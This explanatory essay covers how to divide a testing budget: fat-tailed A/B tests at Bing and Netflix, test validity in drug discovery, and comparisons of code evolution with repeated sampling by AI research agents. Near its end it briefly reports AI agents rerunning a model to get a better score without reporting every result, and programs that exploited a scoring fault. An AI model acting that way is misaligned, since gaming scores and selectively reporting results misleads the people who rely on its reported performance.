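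Sequential halving doesn't determine how many ideas to start with, so that number still depends on β or a guess about it. It assumes a fixed budget, whereas other methods keep testing until they reach a chosen level of confidence, such as a 1 percent chance of error. Researchers long wondered which of the two problems is harder. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, showed that working to a fixed budget never takes more tests, apart from logarithmic factors. Their proof converts any fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. The searcher runs the method several times with equal shares of the budget, requiring near certainty in the first run and less confidence in each later one, and takes the answer from the first run that finishes within its share.

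### When every good idea can be used

A bakery that needs one loaf has to find the best recipe, but many organisations can use every good idea they find, which changes how they should allocate their tests. Internet companies are the best-studied example. In an A/B test, the company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't see it. Each test needs its own group, so the budget is the number of users.

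*A/B Testing*, an early draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), defines the A/B testing problem as how to divide N users among tests of many ideas. The company sets the size of every test in advance, then adopts every idea whose expected value is above zero, given the test result and what the company knows about ideas in general. Most ideas are slightly harmful, so without a test the company would leave its product unchanged.

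"A/B Testing with Fat Tails" found that the best plan depends on the tail of the distribution of idea quality. If the tail is thin and users are scarce, a company should run large tests on a few ideas. If the tail is fat enough, it should test every idea, even if that makes each test small.

A small test of a typical idea is nearly useless when tails are thin. Its result is too noisy to overturn the presumption that the idea is mildly harmful, so the company would make the same decision without the test. The test starts to affect decisions only once it reaches a certain size. When tails are fat, a few ideas have effects so large that even a small test reveals them, and these ideas account for most of the total value.

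The dividing line depends on how fast the tail falls. Suppose the chance that an idea's value exceeds δ falls as δ^(−α), where α is 1 divided by the tail index γ. A simplified version of their argument has three steps:

- Detecting an effect of size δ takes a number of users proportional to 1/δ². A company that looks only for effects larger than δ can therefore run a number of tests proportional to δ².
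- Each test has a chance proportional to δ^(−α) of being on an idea that good.
- Each such idea is worth about δ or more.

Multiplying these together gives a total value proportional to δ^(3−α). If α is below 3, the total rises with δ, so the company gains by running more and smaller tests that catch only the biggest effects. If α is above 3, the total falls as δ rises, so fewer, larger tests are better. Splitting a small test into two tests of half the size, on two different ideas, raises the expected gain by 41 percent at α = 2 and lowers it by 29 percent at α = 4.

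The third moment of a distribution is the average of the cube of its values. With a tail of this kind, it is finite if α is above 3 and infinite if α is below 3, so Azevedo and colleagues describe the dividing line as whether the third moment exists. The cube appears because a bigger effect is worth more, in proportion to δ, and is easier to detect, in proportion to δ².

### What Microsoft's tests showed

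To find out which side of the threshold a real company was on, they studied A/B tests at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They analysed 1,466 of 1,505 experiments, after removing some with engineering and design problems. The average test included about 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which the user seemed to find what they wanted.

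Most ideas did almost nothing. The middle half of the measured effects spanned 0.036 percentage points, but the largest effect was 1.525 percent. Practitioners valued a 1 percent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars. Adopting every idea would have made Bing slightly worse. The estimate of α for the success rate was 1.15, far below 3. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, a 2019 overview by most of the same team, reports an estimate of about 1.31 and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

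With tails this fat, small tests capture much of the value of large ones. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a test with 1 million users would capture 75 percent of the value of one with 20 million. Twenty such tests would therefore produce 15 times the value of the single large one, provided that Bing had 20 ideas of equal quality. A smaller change, testing 20 percent more ideas with the same total number of users, would raise the gains by 18.49 percent. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes another prepublication version, in which the gain was 17.05 percent and the top 2 percent of ideas accounted for 74.8 percent of past gains. The figures changed between versions, but the final paper, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), still concludes that simple changes to business practices could make Bing more productive.

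Bing could probably have found the extra ideas among those it had already rejected. In one part of the company, human raters reviewed ideas before A/B testing and rejected about 20 percent. A preliminary analysis suggested that the review predicted the A/B results poorly, so the rejected ideas might have been as good as the others. If so, the company was paying for a review that removed a fifth of its chances of a big win.

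That analysis could only compare ideas that had already passed the filter, because the rejected ideas never had A/B tests. A filter that reliably removed terrible ideas could still look useless in it.

Other evidence from Microsoft suggests that experts struggle to pick winners in advance. The abstract of *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* says that the company's results were humbling and cast doubt on the value of ranking ideas before testing them. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests*, describe a 2012 proposal to change how Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but managers gave it a low priority among hundreds of other ideas. When an engineer tested it, it raised revenue by 12 percent. One story proves little, since people rarely write about low-priority ideas that deserved their ranking. But with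 fat tails, a filter that wrongly rejects one idea like that can lose more than it saves by rejecting a hundred bad ones.

Bing's engineers, who knew the product well, proposed the ideas, so the evidence is about choosing which ideas to test and doesn't show that anyone could have come up with them. It also comes from a mature product that already had most of the obvious improvements. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to younger products, or to fields such as anti-poverty programmes.

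The best split also depends on the measure. For the two measures of long-term engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important, the estimates of α were about 4 and 3.8, which would favour large tests. These measures are so hard to shift that the data provide little information about their tails, but the spectacular wins may have been partly a feature of the short-term scores.

### When a big result needs repeating

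With fat tails, how much a searcher should trust a surprising result also depends on its size. If Bing's ideas instead followed a bell curve with roughly the same variance as in the data, the best estimate of an idea's true effect would be about 60 percent closer to the average than the measured effect, whatever its size. With fat tails, a modest gain is probably luck, because few ideas have even modest effects, and the estimate should move almost all the way back to the average. But a huge gain is probably real, because a huge effect is more likely than a huge error. Repeat tests are therefore most useful for results in between.

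Azevedo and colleagues calculated that if adopting an idea costs nothing, Bing should adopt any idea with a p-value below 32 percent. The p-value is the chance that an idea with no effect would produce a result at least that good. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01 percent gain is worth, the threshold drops to 0.85 percent. Under fat tails, even a small cost rules out all the modest gains, which were mostly luck.

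This reasoning requires that the errors follow a bell curve. The 2018 draft points out that a few broken experiments could create huge false effects, which would make the ideas appear to have fat tails when they don't. One of its examples is a test that loads the new version of a page more slowly than the old one. The team removed every experiment that showed signs of such faults, but any they missed would have lowered the estimate of α.

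### Many small tests without fat tails

Running many small tests can be better than running a few big ones, even for a company with thin-tailed ideas. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) modelled Netflix's ideas with bell curves, which have thin tails, and found that the company should run several orders of magnitude more tests if tests cost nothing. Netflix's tests typically had several million users each, out of a pool of 250 million in their example.

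The two results are compatible. Thin tails mean each test has a minimum useful size. If the budget is smaller than that, the company should run a single test. If the budget is much larger, it should run as many tests of the ideal size as its budget and supply of ideas allow. The 2018 result about concentrating on a few ideas holds only when users are scarce enough.

The best number of users per test can be surprisingly small. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (2020), Azevedo, Mao and colleagues derived a formula for the value of a test when the effects of ideas follow a bell curve. Suppose the average idea is harmful by half the standard deviation of these effects. The best test then has an error with a standard deviation about 1.6 times that of the effects. Such a test is too noisy to reveal much about any single idea. But if there are enough ideas to test, dividing the users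 among tests of this size produces about three times as much value as dividing them among larger tests whose errors have half the standard deviation of the effects.

Sudijono and colleagues also found that the usual rule for adopting a change, a p-value below 5 percent, was far too strict for Netflix if changes cost nothing to adopt. The best threshold was closer to 50 percent, and in one simulation the usual rule lost nearly 80 percent of the possible gains. The 5 percent threshold would be right only if adopting a change cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. The researchers consider the first condition realistic for some ideas but not others.

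Netflix would have gained little from testing on more users, but it would have kept gaining from testing more ideas of the same quality. More varied ideas would also have helped, even if their average quality had stayed the same. This setting seems to suit language models, which can propose ideas very cheaply, but only if their ideas are as good and as varied as the staff's.

### Costs and missed discoveries

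The best number of tests depends on costs that are hard to measure. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) criticises the framework of Azevedo and colleagues for ignoring false discoveries and the cost of adopting changes. The second criticism is only partly fair, since Azevedo and colleagues include adoption costs in their 2019 overview. When Sudijono and colleagues added a fixed cost per test, the best number of tests fell but was still at least several times Netflix's actual number. They also mention that every change makes a product more complicated, which no budget records.

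False discoveries matter less in these models than in science. A company that adopts a useless change loses almost nothing, whereas a researcher who publishes a useless result may send others in the wrong direction for years. A rule that accepts results with a p-value near 50 percent therefore suits a company adding up small gains, but it would be far too lax for a journal.

Some searchers want to make one discovery as quickly as possible. Schmit and colleagues studied this problem in 2019, assuming a steady stream of users and an endless supply of ideas. According to Sudijono and colleagues, the best strategy is close to running many short, weak tests one after another and quickly abandoning any idea that looks unpromising. This strategy misses many good ideas, but the searcher can find another because the supply is endless.

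Many small tests are a good way to find something valuable, but they are a poor way to check a fixed list of ideas when it is important not to miss any that work. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) addresses this problem by dividing a fixed budget among a known set of experiments to limit the chance of missing a real effect in each one.

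### Where the models break down

All these models treat ideas as independent draws, so if many recipes are slight variations on the same loaf, a bakery that follows the formulas will test too many. But if similar recipes tend to have similar results, one test is evidence about many recipes, and the bakery can use that to do better than any method that treats each recipe separately. Carpentier and Valko deliberately left out this kind of information because it isn't always available.

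The A/B testing models also assume that gains add up, so that two changes worth 1 percent each are worth 2 percent together. Azevedo and colleagues defend this as standard practice in the industry, where companies run many tests in parallel and analyse each one separately. The assumption is less plausible in research where ideas compete to solve the same problem. Two drugs that block the same enzyme may do no more together than either does alone. If the searcher can use only one idea, the value lies in the best result, as it did for the bakery.

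Finally, the models assume that test errors average out to zero and that the searcher reports every result. The first assumption fails when a test is wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging cannot correct that error. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues caught rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score violated the second assumption.

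## When is a better test worth more than more trials?

Repeat presses average out the random errors in the bakery's gauge, but they can't correct an error that is the same every time. For example, if the softest loaves tend to be the blandest, judging loaves by softness will favor bland bread, however many readings the bakery takes.

Statisticians distinguish a test's reliability from its predictive validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same candidate much the same score each time. Its predictive validity is the correlation between candidates' scores and their true value. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means picking by score is no better than picking at random.

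Repeating a test makes it predict better, but only up to a limit. Suppose perfectly measured softness has a correlation of 0.6 with the quality of the bread, and the error in one press varies as much as softness does. The average of m presses then has a correlation of 0.6 × √(m/(m + 1)) with quality. That is 0.42 for one press, 0.54 for four and just under 0.60 for a hundred. To get past 0.6, the bakery has to measure something other than softness.

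### How much a better test is worth

The benefit of a higher correlation is easy to calculate if scores and true values are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and that true value rises with the score along a straight line. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and call the score X, the true value V and the correlation ρ. Then

V = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z stands for everything about a candidate's value that the test misses. Z has an average of zero and is independent of X, so picking the highest of n scores does nothing to select for it. The winner's Z is therefore zero on average, and its expected true value is ρ times the expected maximum of n draws.

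| Candidates | Winner's average score | Average true value, ρ = 0.5 | Average true value, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 175 | 2.70 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

When a test's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates is on average 1.62 standard deviations better than the average candidate. With a correlation of 0.6, 175 candidates are enough to do as well, based on the exact maxima listed in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With the 0.5 test, a searcher would need nearly 12,000 candidates to match what the 0.6 test achieves with 1,000.

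If both tests cost $1,000 per candidate, replacing 1,000 trials with 175 saves $825,000, so it is worth spending up to that much to develop the better test. If the better test already exists but costs more to run, it is worth using at up to 5.7 times the price per candidate. This break-even ratio is about 1.6 for a search of ten candidates and more than 40 for a search of a million. A better test is worth more in a bigger search because true value rises in direct proportion to ρ but only with roughly the square root of the logarithm of n.

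In this model, more trials raise the average true value of the selected candidate as long as ρ is above zero, but each added trial helps less. With ρ at 0.5, going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.48 standard deviations of true value, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.31. This assumes that average true value keeps rising in a straight line with test score, even at the highest scores. Specification gaming can bend that line so far that further selection lowers true value.

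### The winner's curse

With ρ at 0.5, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an average score of 3.24 but an average true value of only 1.62. Statisticians call this shortfall the winner's curse. It equals (1 − ρ) times the expected maximum score. A larger search finds a better winner on average, but it also increases the shortfall, from 0.77 with ten candidates to 1.93 with 10,000.

Scores are therefore a poor way to compare searches that used different tests. The best of 175 candidates on the better test scores 2.70, and the best of 1,000 on the worse test scores 3.24, yet the two are equally good on average. Anyone who knows each test's ρ can correct for this by multiplying the winning score by it.

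Even when a gauge measures softness exactly, the softest loaf will usually stand out less in quality than in softness. If the two have a correlation of 0.6, the softest of 1,000 loaves will read 3.24 standard deviations above the mean every time you press it, but its quality will average only 1.94 above.

The top-scoring candidate is also unlikely to be the best one. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, attributes this to how many candidates score just below the top. Scores more than three standard deviations above the mean are about 40 times as common as scores more than four above, so the larger group has many more chances to include a candidate that is outstanding in ways the test misses.

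### Searching for rare successes

Drug companies search enormous numbers of compounds, very few of which would help a patient. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models this search as a series of three decision stages. In discovery, companies screen compounds cheaply. In preclinical work, they look more closely at those that pass, often by testing them in animals. They then run clinical trials in people, after which the regulator makes the final judgment.

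The pool starts with A good compounds, which would win approval if a company developed them fully, and U bad ones, which would not, with U far larger than A. Each stage passes some share of the good compounds (the true positive rate) and some share of the bad ones (the false positive rate). Each stage therefore multiplies the ratio of good to bad compounds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. If every stage passes half of the good compounds and one in 20 of the bad, the ratio grows tenfold each time. A pool with one good compound per 100,000 bad ones would have only one per 100 after all three stages.

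A compound passes a stage if its score reaches the decision threshold. If the threshold is 2.32 standard deviations above average, the company has to screen about 100 compounds for each one that passes. At 3.09 standard deviations, it has to screen about 1,000. Scannell and Bosley therefore use the threshold to measure screening power as well as strictness. A compound is truly good if its real value in patients reaches a second threshold, which rises when regulators become stricter or existing drugs improve.

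They mainly measure success by the share of passing compounds that are truly good, because each surviving compound costs more at every later stage. They ran the model with one good compound in 100 and again with one in 100,000. Over much of the range, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many compounds did, and they conclude that a change of 0.1 can offset even a hundredfold difference in screening power. When the correlation was very low, screening several orders of magnitude more compounds made almost no difference.

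*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, describes a company that screens 10,000 compounds for each one it takes forward, when one compound in 1,000 is good. If the test's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with true value, about 5 percent of the compounds taken forward are good. If the correlation is 0.5, about 10 percent are. Getting to 10 percent with the worse test would take about 40 times as much screening. The formula for average true value gives a figure nearer 80, so the better test's advantage doesn't depend on the paper's choice of measure. In the paper's financial model, raising the correlation by 0.1 was worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug launched.

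The 2016 model leaves out sampling error, so its correlations are upper limits that repeat testing can approach but not exceed. The later paper includes sampling error, on the grounds that a manager deciding whether to believe a result needs to allow for both that error and the limits of the test itself. The findings apply mainly before clinical trials, while good candidates are still rare. Scannell and Bosley also tried distributions other than the bell curve and found mostly similar results.

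### Combining imperfect tests

A searcher who can't find one excellent test may be able to combine several mediocre ones. This helps only if the tests don't all make the same mistakes. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with true value and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of 0.63. With four such tests, the correlation rises to 0.76. If all four make exactly the same errors, it stays at 0.5.

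Companies often apply tests one after another instead, and reject any compound that fails one. In Scannell and Bosley's example, one compound in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome finds one good compound for every 14 screened. Two tests with correlations of 0.7, both with the outcome and with each other, find one for every 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. The single test also leaves a higher share of good compounds among those that pass. Adding a second test can lower that share if it correlates strongly with the first but only weakly with the outcome. Agreement between two laboratory tests is therefore weak evidence that either predicts what happens in patients.

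Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he looks for "uncorrelated wrongness". He co-founded the company Etheros after one type of compound produced positive results in 12 blinded studies of macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with conditions ranging from crushed spines to normal ageing. Each test is a poor guide to human disease, but for different reasons. The reasoning is sound, but Etheros is a weak example of it until its drugs work in people.

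### Cheaper screening and costlier drugs

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drugs became more expensive to develop even as the tools for finding them became cheaper. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. From the mid-1990s, automated screening cut the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein tenfold. Yet the research cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Scannell and others named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, because it is Moore's law backwards.

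Their explanation is that good tests become redundant because they succeed. Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion led to safe, effective drugs, and once those drugs were cheap, researchers had little reason to search for more. Poor tests produce few cures, so researchers who have nothing better keep using them. The average validity of the tests in use could then fall for decades, and even a small fall would cancel a large gain in screening power.

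They also suspect that companies gave up validity for speed, and antibiotics are their best example. Around 1930, Gerhard Domagk discovered the first sulfa drug after testing probably no more than several hundred dyes in infected mice as well as bacterial cultures. The dye that gave him the lead had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form. Seven decades later, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screening campaigns against isolated bacterial proteins, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Many compounds that blocked the proteins probably couldn't get into a living bacterium and stay there.

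Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. The formula for average true value gives 2.20 standard deviations for the first search and 1.06 for the second. On that measure, seven compounds on the better test would match the 10 million. But nobody measured either correlation, so these figures show only that validity could explain the reversal. GlaxoSmithKline was also looking for drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and its library contained few compounds of the right chemical type.

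### Rival explanations

Scannell's own 2012 diagnosis listed four causes: new drugs have to beat a growing stock of cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, companies responded to problems by spending more, and researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would help. He told Lubroth that all four are still broadly right for the period up to 2010. Jackson, Racz and colleagues (2023), in *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, add mergers that close research projects, but they mainly blame scientific problems, including irreproducible results and laboratory models that poorly represent human disease. *Managing risks in drug discovery* points to rising failure rates in clinical trials, especially in Phase II, where lack of efficacy is the main cause of failure.

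Some of these causes would work through the same mathematics. Better existing drugs and stricter regulators raise the standard that a compound must meet, so good compounds become rarer. If the standard in the 2022 example rose until only one compound in 10,000 met it, the share of good ones among those taken forward would drop from 10 percent to about 2 percent, even if the tests were no worse and the correlation stayed at 0.5. The historical trend alone therefore can't show how much of the decline came from falling validity.

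Another common explanation is that researchers have already found the easiest drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that this risks circularity, because the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that finding them costs more. Their own hypothesis runs a similar risk. They cite very high success rates for acid-blocking drugs and very low ones for cancer drugs as a sign of good and bad tests, but some diseases may simply be harder to treat. Human genetics provides better evidence, because researchers can assess it before a drug succeeds or fails. Drug projects are roughly twice as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports their target.

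The decline has stopped. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010. *The endless frontier* argues that productivity has recently risen. But *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers more than 80,000 clinical trials, finds that the industry's problems persist and puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion. Financial returns are also an unclear guide. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the projected return on research at 7.0 percent in 2025, but at only 2.9 percent without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes.

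Early results from AI in drug development are compatible with the emphasis on validity. At small drug companies, programmes that used AI passed Phase I 75 percent of the time, well above comparable programmes without it, according to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. In Phase II they did no better than the others. Phase I mainly tests safety, and Phase II gives the first substantial evidence of whether a drug works. The largest group of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, so AI may have improved the molecules more than the choice of targets. But the sample is small, and success rates across the industry haven't changed.

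### Building the test

Expertise contributes most by making the test valid. A chemist's gut feeling about a compound is also a test, with its own predictive validity, but it can rank only the compounds the chemist has time to consider. A better laboratory test improves every choice, however large the search.

Research on stroke shows what this kind of expertise involves. By 2007, at least 883 candidate drugs had shown some benefit in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in patients, and only two clearly worked. In 19 published animal studies of one failed drug, tirilazad, the typical delay between the stroke and the treatment was ten minutes, compared with five hours in the human trials. Repeating the animal studies would have confirmed their results without revealing this problem, but a doctor who knew how long patients take to reach hospital could have spotted it before anyone tested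 a drug.

A less realistic test can be better if it is more reliable. Scientists isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but for years could hardly grow it in cells, and the few early tests gave such weak signals that they were of little use. A decade later, researchers built replicons, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves inside cells but lack the genes for the virus's outer structure. Replicons leave out part of the natural infection, but they kept the machinery that a drug needed to block and gave the clear, repeatable results that earlier tests had not.

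Judging a test in advance is hard. Companies give people only the compounds that passed, so they never learn which rejected ones would have worked, and it can take hundreds of compounds to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. *Evaluation of animal models of neurobehavioral disorders* adds that where few effective drugs exist, there is little to check a test against, and that relying too heavily on known drugs can produce tests that miss new kinds of treatment. Scannell and colleagues recommend a structured comparison of the test with the human disease. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to set this up and then a week or two for each rodent model. Scannell has an interest in the conclusion, because he has sold consulting services to companies that market such tests. Even so, a few weeks' work costs little compared with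 the roughly $100 million that a company spends to bring one candidate to clinical trials.

Companies still underinvest in better tests, partly because rivals can share the benefit. Cancer researchers told Scannell that once they publish early clinical results, competitors can pursue the same target without paying for the test that identified it. A new molecule is much easier to patent than a better test.

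Searching more widely becomes worthwhile again once the test is valid. In Scannell and Bosley's model, extra screening raises the success rate substantially only when test results already correlate strongly with outcomes in patients. After replicons made it possible to test compounds against hepatitis C, companies screened large numbers of them, and the drugs that followed cure most patients.

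## Do AI research agents gain more from reasoning or from repeated sampling?

In much AI research, each attempt at a problem is a program that can be run and scored automatically within minutes, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts. Testing one more candidate in drug discovery, by contrast, can take days of laboratory work. An AI agent can start every attempt from the same instructions and keep the best result, or it can read its earlier attempts and their scores, work out what went wrong and revise. Revising uses more computation per attempt because the model also has to read its old work. A fair comparison therefore holds the model and the total budget fixed and changes only the search method. Several teams published comparisons of roughly this kind in 2026.

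### Code evolution and two simpler rivals

Code evolution is the best-known form of revision. The system gives a language model some of the best and most varied programs so far and prompts it to write an improved version. A scoring program runs the result, and good versions join the pool for later prompts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical records this way. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is a similar open-source system with tens of adjustable settings.

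*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests how much this machinery adds by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in a single file of code. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times, runs every program and keeps the best. Sequential conditioned sampling generates programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran without errors, along with their scores. The process starts again from nothing after ten batches. The model sees earlier work under this second method, but the selection never favours higher-scoring programs.

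Independent sampling, sequential conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve were each tested on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. Showing the model earlier programs seems to have helped, but ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate rules for choosing which ones to show had no visible benefit.

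The weak point in Gideoni and colleagues' study is that they had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and single runs can mislead. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three code-evolution systems over 40 runs each. On a task about planning data transfers between cloud services, the system whose runs scored worst on average also produced the best single run.

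The simple methods also did well on hard optimisation problems. When Gideoni and colleagues let each method write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight problems out of ten. Independent sampling did worse in machine-learning competitions. Programs written in one go almost never ran, because the data had small quirks that the instructions didn't mention, so the researchers had to let the model read the error messages and debug each program. Even then, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an agent designed for such competitions, in only two competitions out of ten, while sequential conditioned sampling did so in six.

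### Counting tokens instead of attempts

Most comparisons in this field give each method the same number of attempts, which favours code evolution. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the logs of 600 runs by three code-evolution systems on five tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. One attempt by these systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), while an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. With equal numbers of attempts, code evolution used about six times as much computation as independent sampling.

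With the same number of tokens, code evolution led by 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

The paper says that code evolution's lead often results from how the budget is counted, but counting in tokens only reduced the average lead from 9 percent to 7 percent. Six times as many draws add little once independent sampling has reached diminishing returns. Excluding programs that exploited a scoring fault made a much bigger difference, cutting one apparent fivefold lead to 2 percent.

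The size of the lead also depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three computer-systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, code evolution led by an average of 30 percent at equal token use. On the data-transfer task it led by more than 50 percent, whereas with GPT-5 mini it had hardly led. The main comparison also ended early, because the independent attempts ran out at about a fifth of the tokens the evolution runs used. Code evolution was still improving at that point, so its lead might have grown with more tokens.

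Revision seems to help most when a good solution can keep improving in small steps, as on the smooth hills of the design-testing models described earlier. The Heilbronn problem is like this, and in the mathematical comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, sequential conditioned sampling had the best result of the three methods on it, while independent sampling had the worst. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Over 64 attempts, code evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first draws. That comparison matched the number of attempts rather than tokens, so prompting alone probably had the smaller budget.

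Agents waste some of their work in a long run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30 percent of the lines agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. On mathematics problems, taking one program from partway through a run and tuning its numerical settings with a standard optimiser could often match the run's final result.

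There is also no general rule for whether to divide a budget into many short runs or a few long ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* looked for the best way to divide about 800 attempts at a scheduling task. One system did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, and another with 36 runs of 22. The researchers could identify these splits only afterwards, from the logs of a much larger set of runs.

### Hints and reformulations

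The people who set up a successful search deserve some of the credit. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result, advice on where to put large and small circles, and the names of suitable optimisation routines. With this prompt, the system found its best packing in three runs out of three. When Gideoni and colleagues removed the hints, it did so in one run out of three. This suggests that the hints help, but with so few runs, a split this lopsided would happen one time in five even if they had no effect.

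The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote them after seeing ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make. Independent sampling did benefit when, in an earlier version of the work, they gave it a function that calculated the best radii exactly for any set of centres. It then found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve within 1,000 attempts.

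Reformulating the problem had a larger effect. One of the nine problems concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which can't both stop being negative very close to zero. Mathematicians want to prove the lowest upper bound they can on a constant that describes this limit. The previous record, 0.3523, came from functions built from four polynomial terms. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods searched functions of that form, and all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight terms. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. Reformulating the problem improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching the old formulation had.

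This example especially favours their argument. With so few numbers to choose, any competent search will find nearly the best combination, and only a wider search space can improve on it. On other problems on the list, the methods ended up with different answers, so better search could still have helped. As expected, though, restricting the search space also lowered the result. With the circles limited to a radius of 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same total of 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without the limit.

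### Choosing a winner from noisy scores

Better search helps little if the scores are too noisy to show which candidate is best. Gideoni and colleagues also tested methods that design scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer one question. They scored each scaffold on 30 questions from a math competition, asking each question three times. A single evaluation usually costs between $1 and $10, so researchers tend to keep these tests small.

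Every search method picked a scaffold that lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on the following year's questions. A simple hand-designed scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and beat all of them. The new questions were probably harder, but most of the extra loss looks like the winner's curse. When the researchers scored the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, their accuracy on the original questions also fell, and the scaffold ShinkaEvolve chose was no better than the one independent sampling chose.

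Their remedy was to give only the top scorers a longer test, much like sequential halving. Retesting the top fifth costs about half as much as giving every scaffold the longer test. With this retest and a more robust way of comparing the finalists, independent sampling yielded a scaffold that beat all the earlier automatic choices and roughly equalled a ten-answer majority vote.

### An agent that follows the scientific method

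*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that had to explain why its attempts failed, which code evolution doesn't require. Before each attempt, the agent wrote down a hypothesis and predicted its score. Afterwards, it had to account for any difference between the prediction and the result. When progress stalled, a second agent suggested a different way of looking at the problem. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. Across 132 datasets, the agent's algorithm scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

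Smith then tested whether the procedure was responsible for the results. After preregistering a plan, Smith ran ten versions of the loop ten times each, with some component removed or changed in most versions. For comparison, Smith collected about 200 single attempts by fresh agents that used the same model but had no memory of earlier attempts. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the best of 15 fresh attempts.

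| Method | Average score after 15 attempts | Tokens used | Best score on real genomic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 111 million | 0.877 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 7 million | 0.874 |
| Best of 15 fresh attempts | 0.846 | about 15 million | 0.876 (best of 197) |

The full procedure did worse than fresh attempts and used more than seven times as many tokens, mainly because the agent kept rereading its records. Its predictions were also of little use. Across the versions that required them, scores fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61 percent of the time. Most misses were overestimates, and the agents got no better at predicting as a run went on.

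But revision itself did well on this test. The minimal loop gave the agent only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline program and its last attempt. It clearly beat fresh attempts and used less than half as many tokens.

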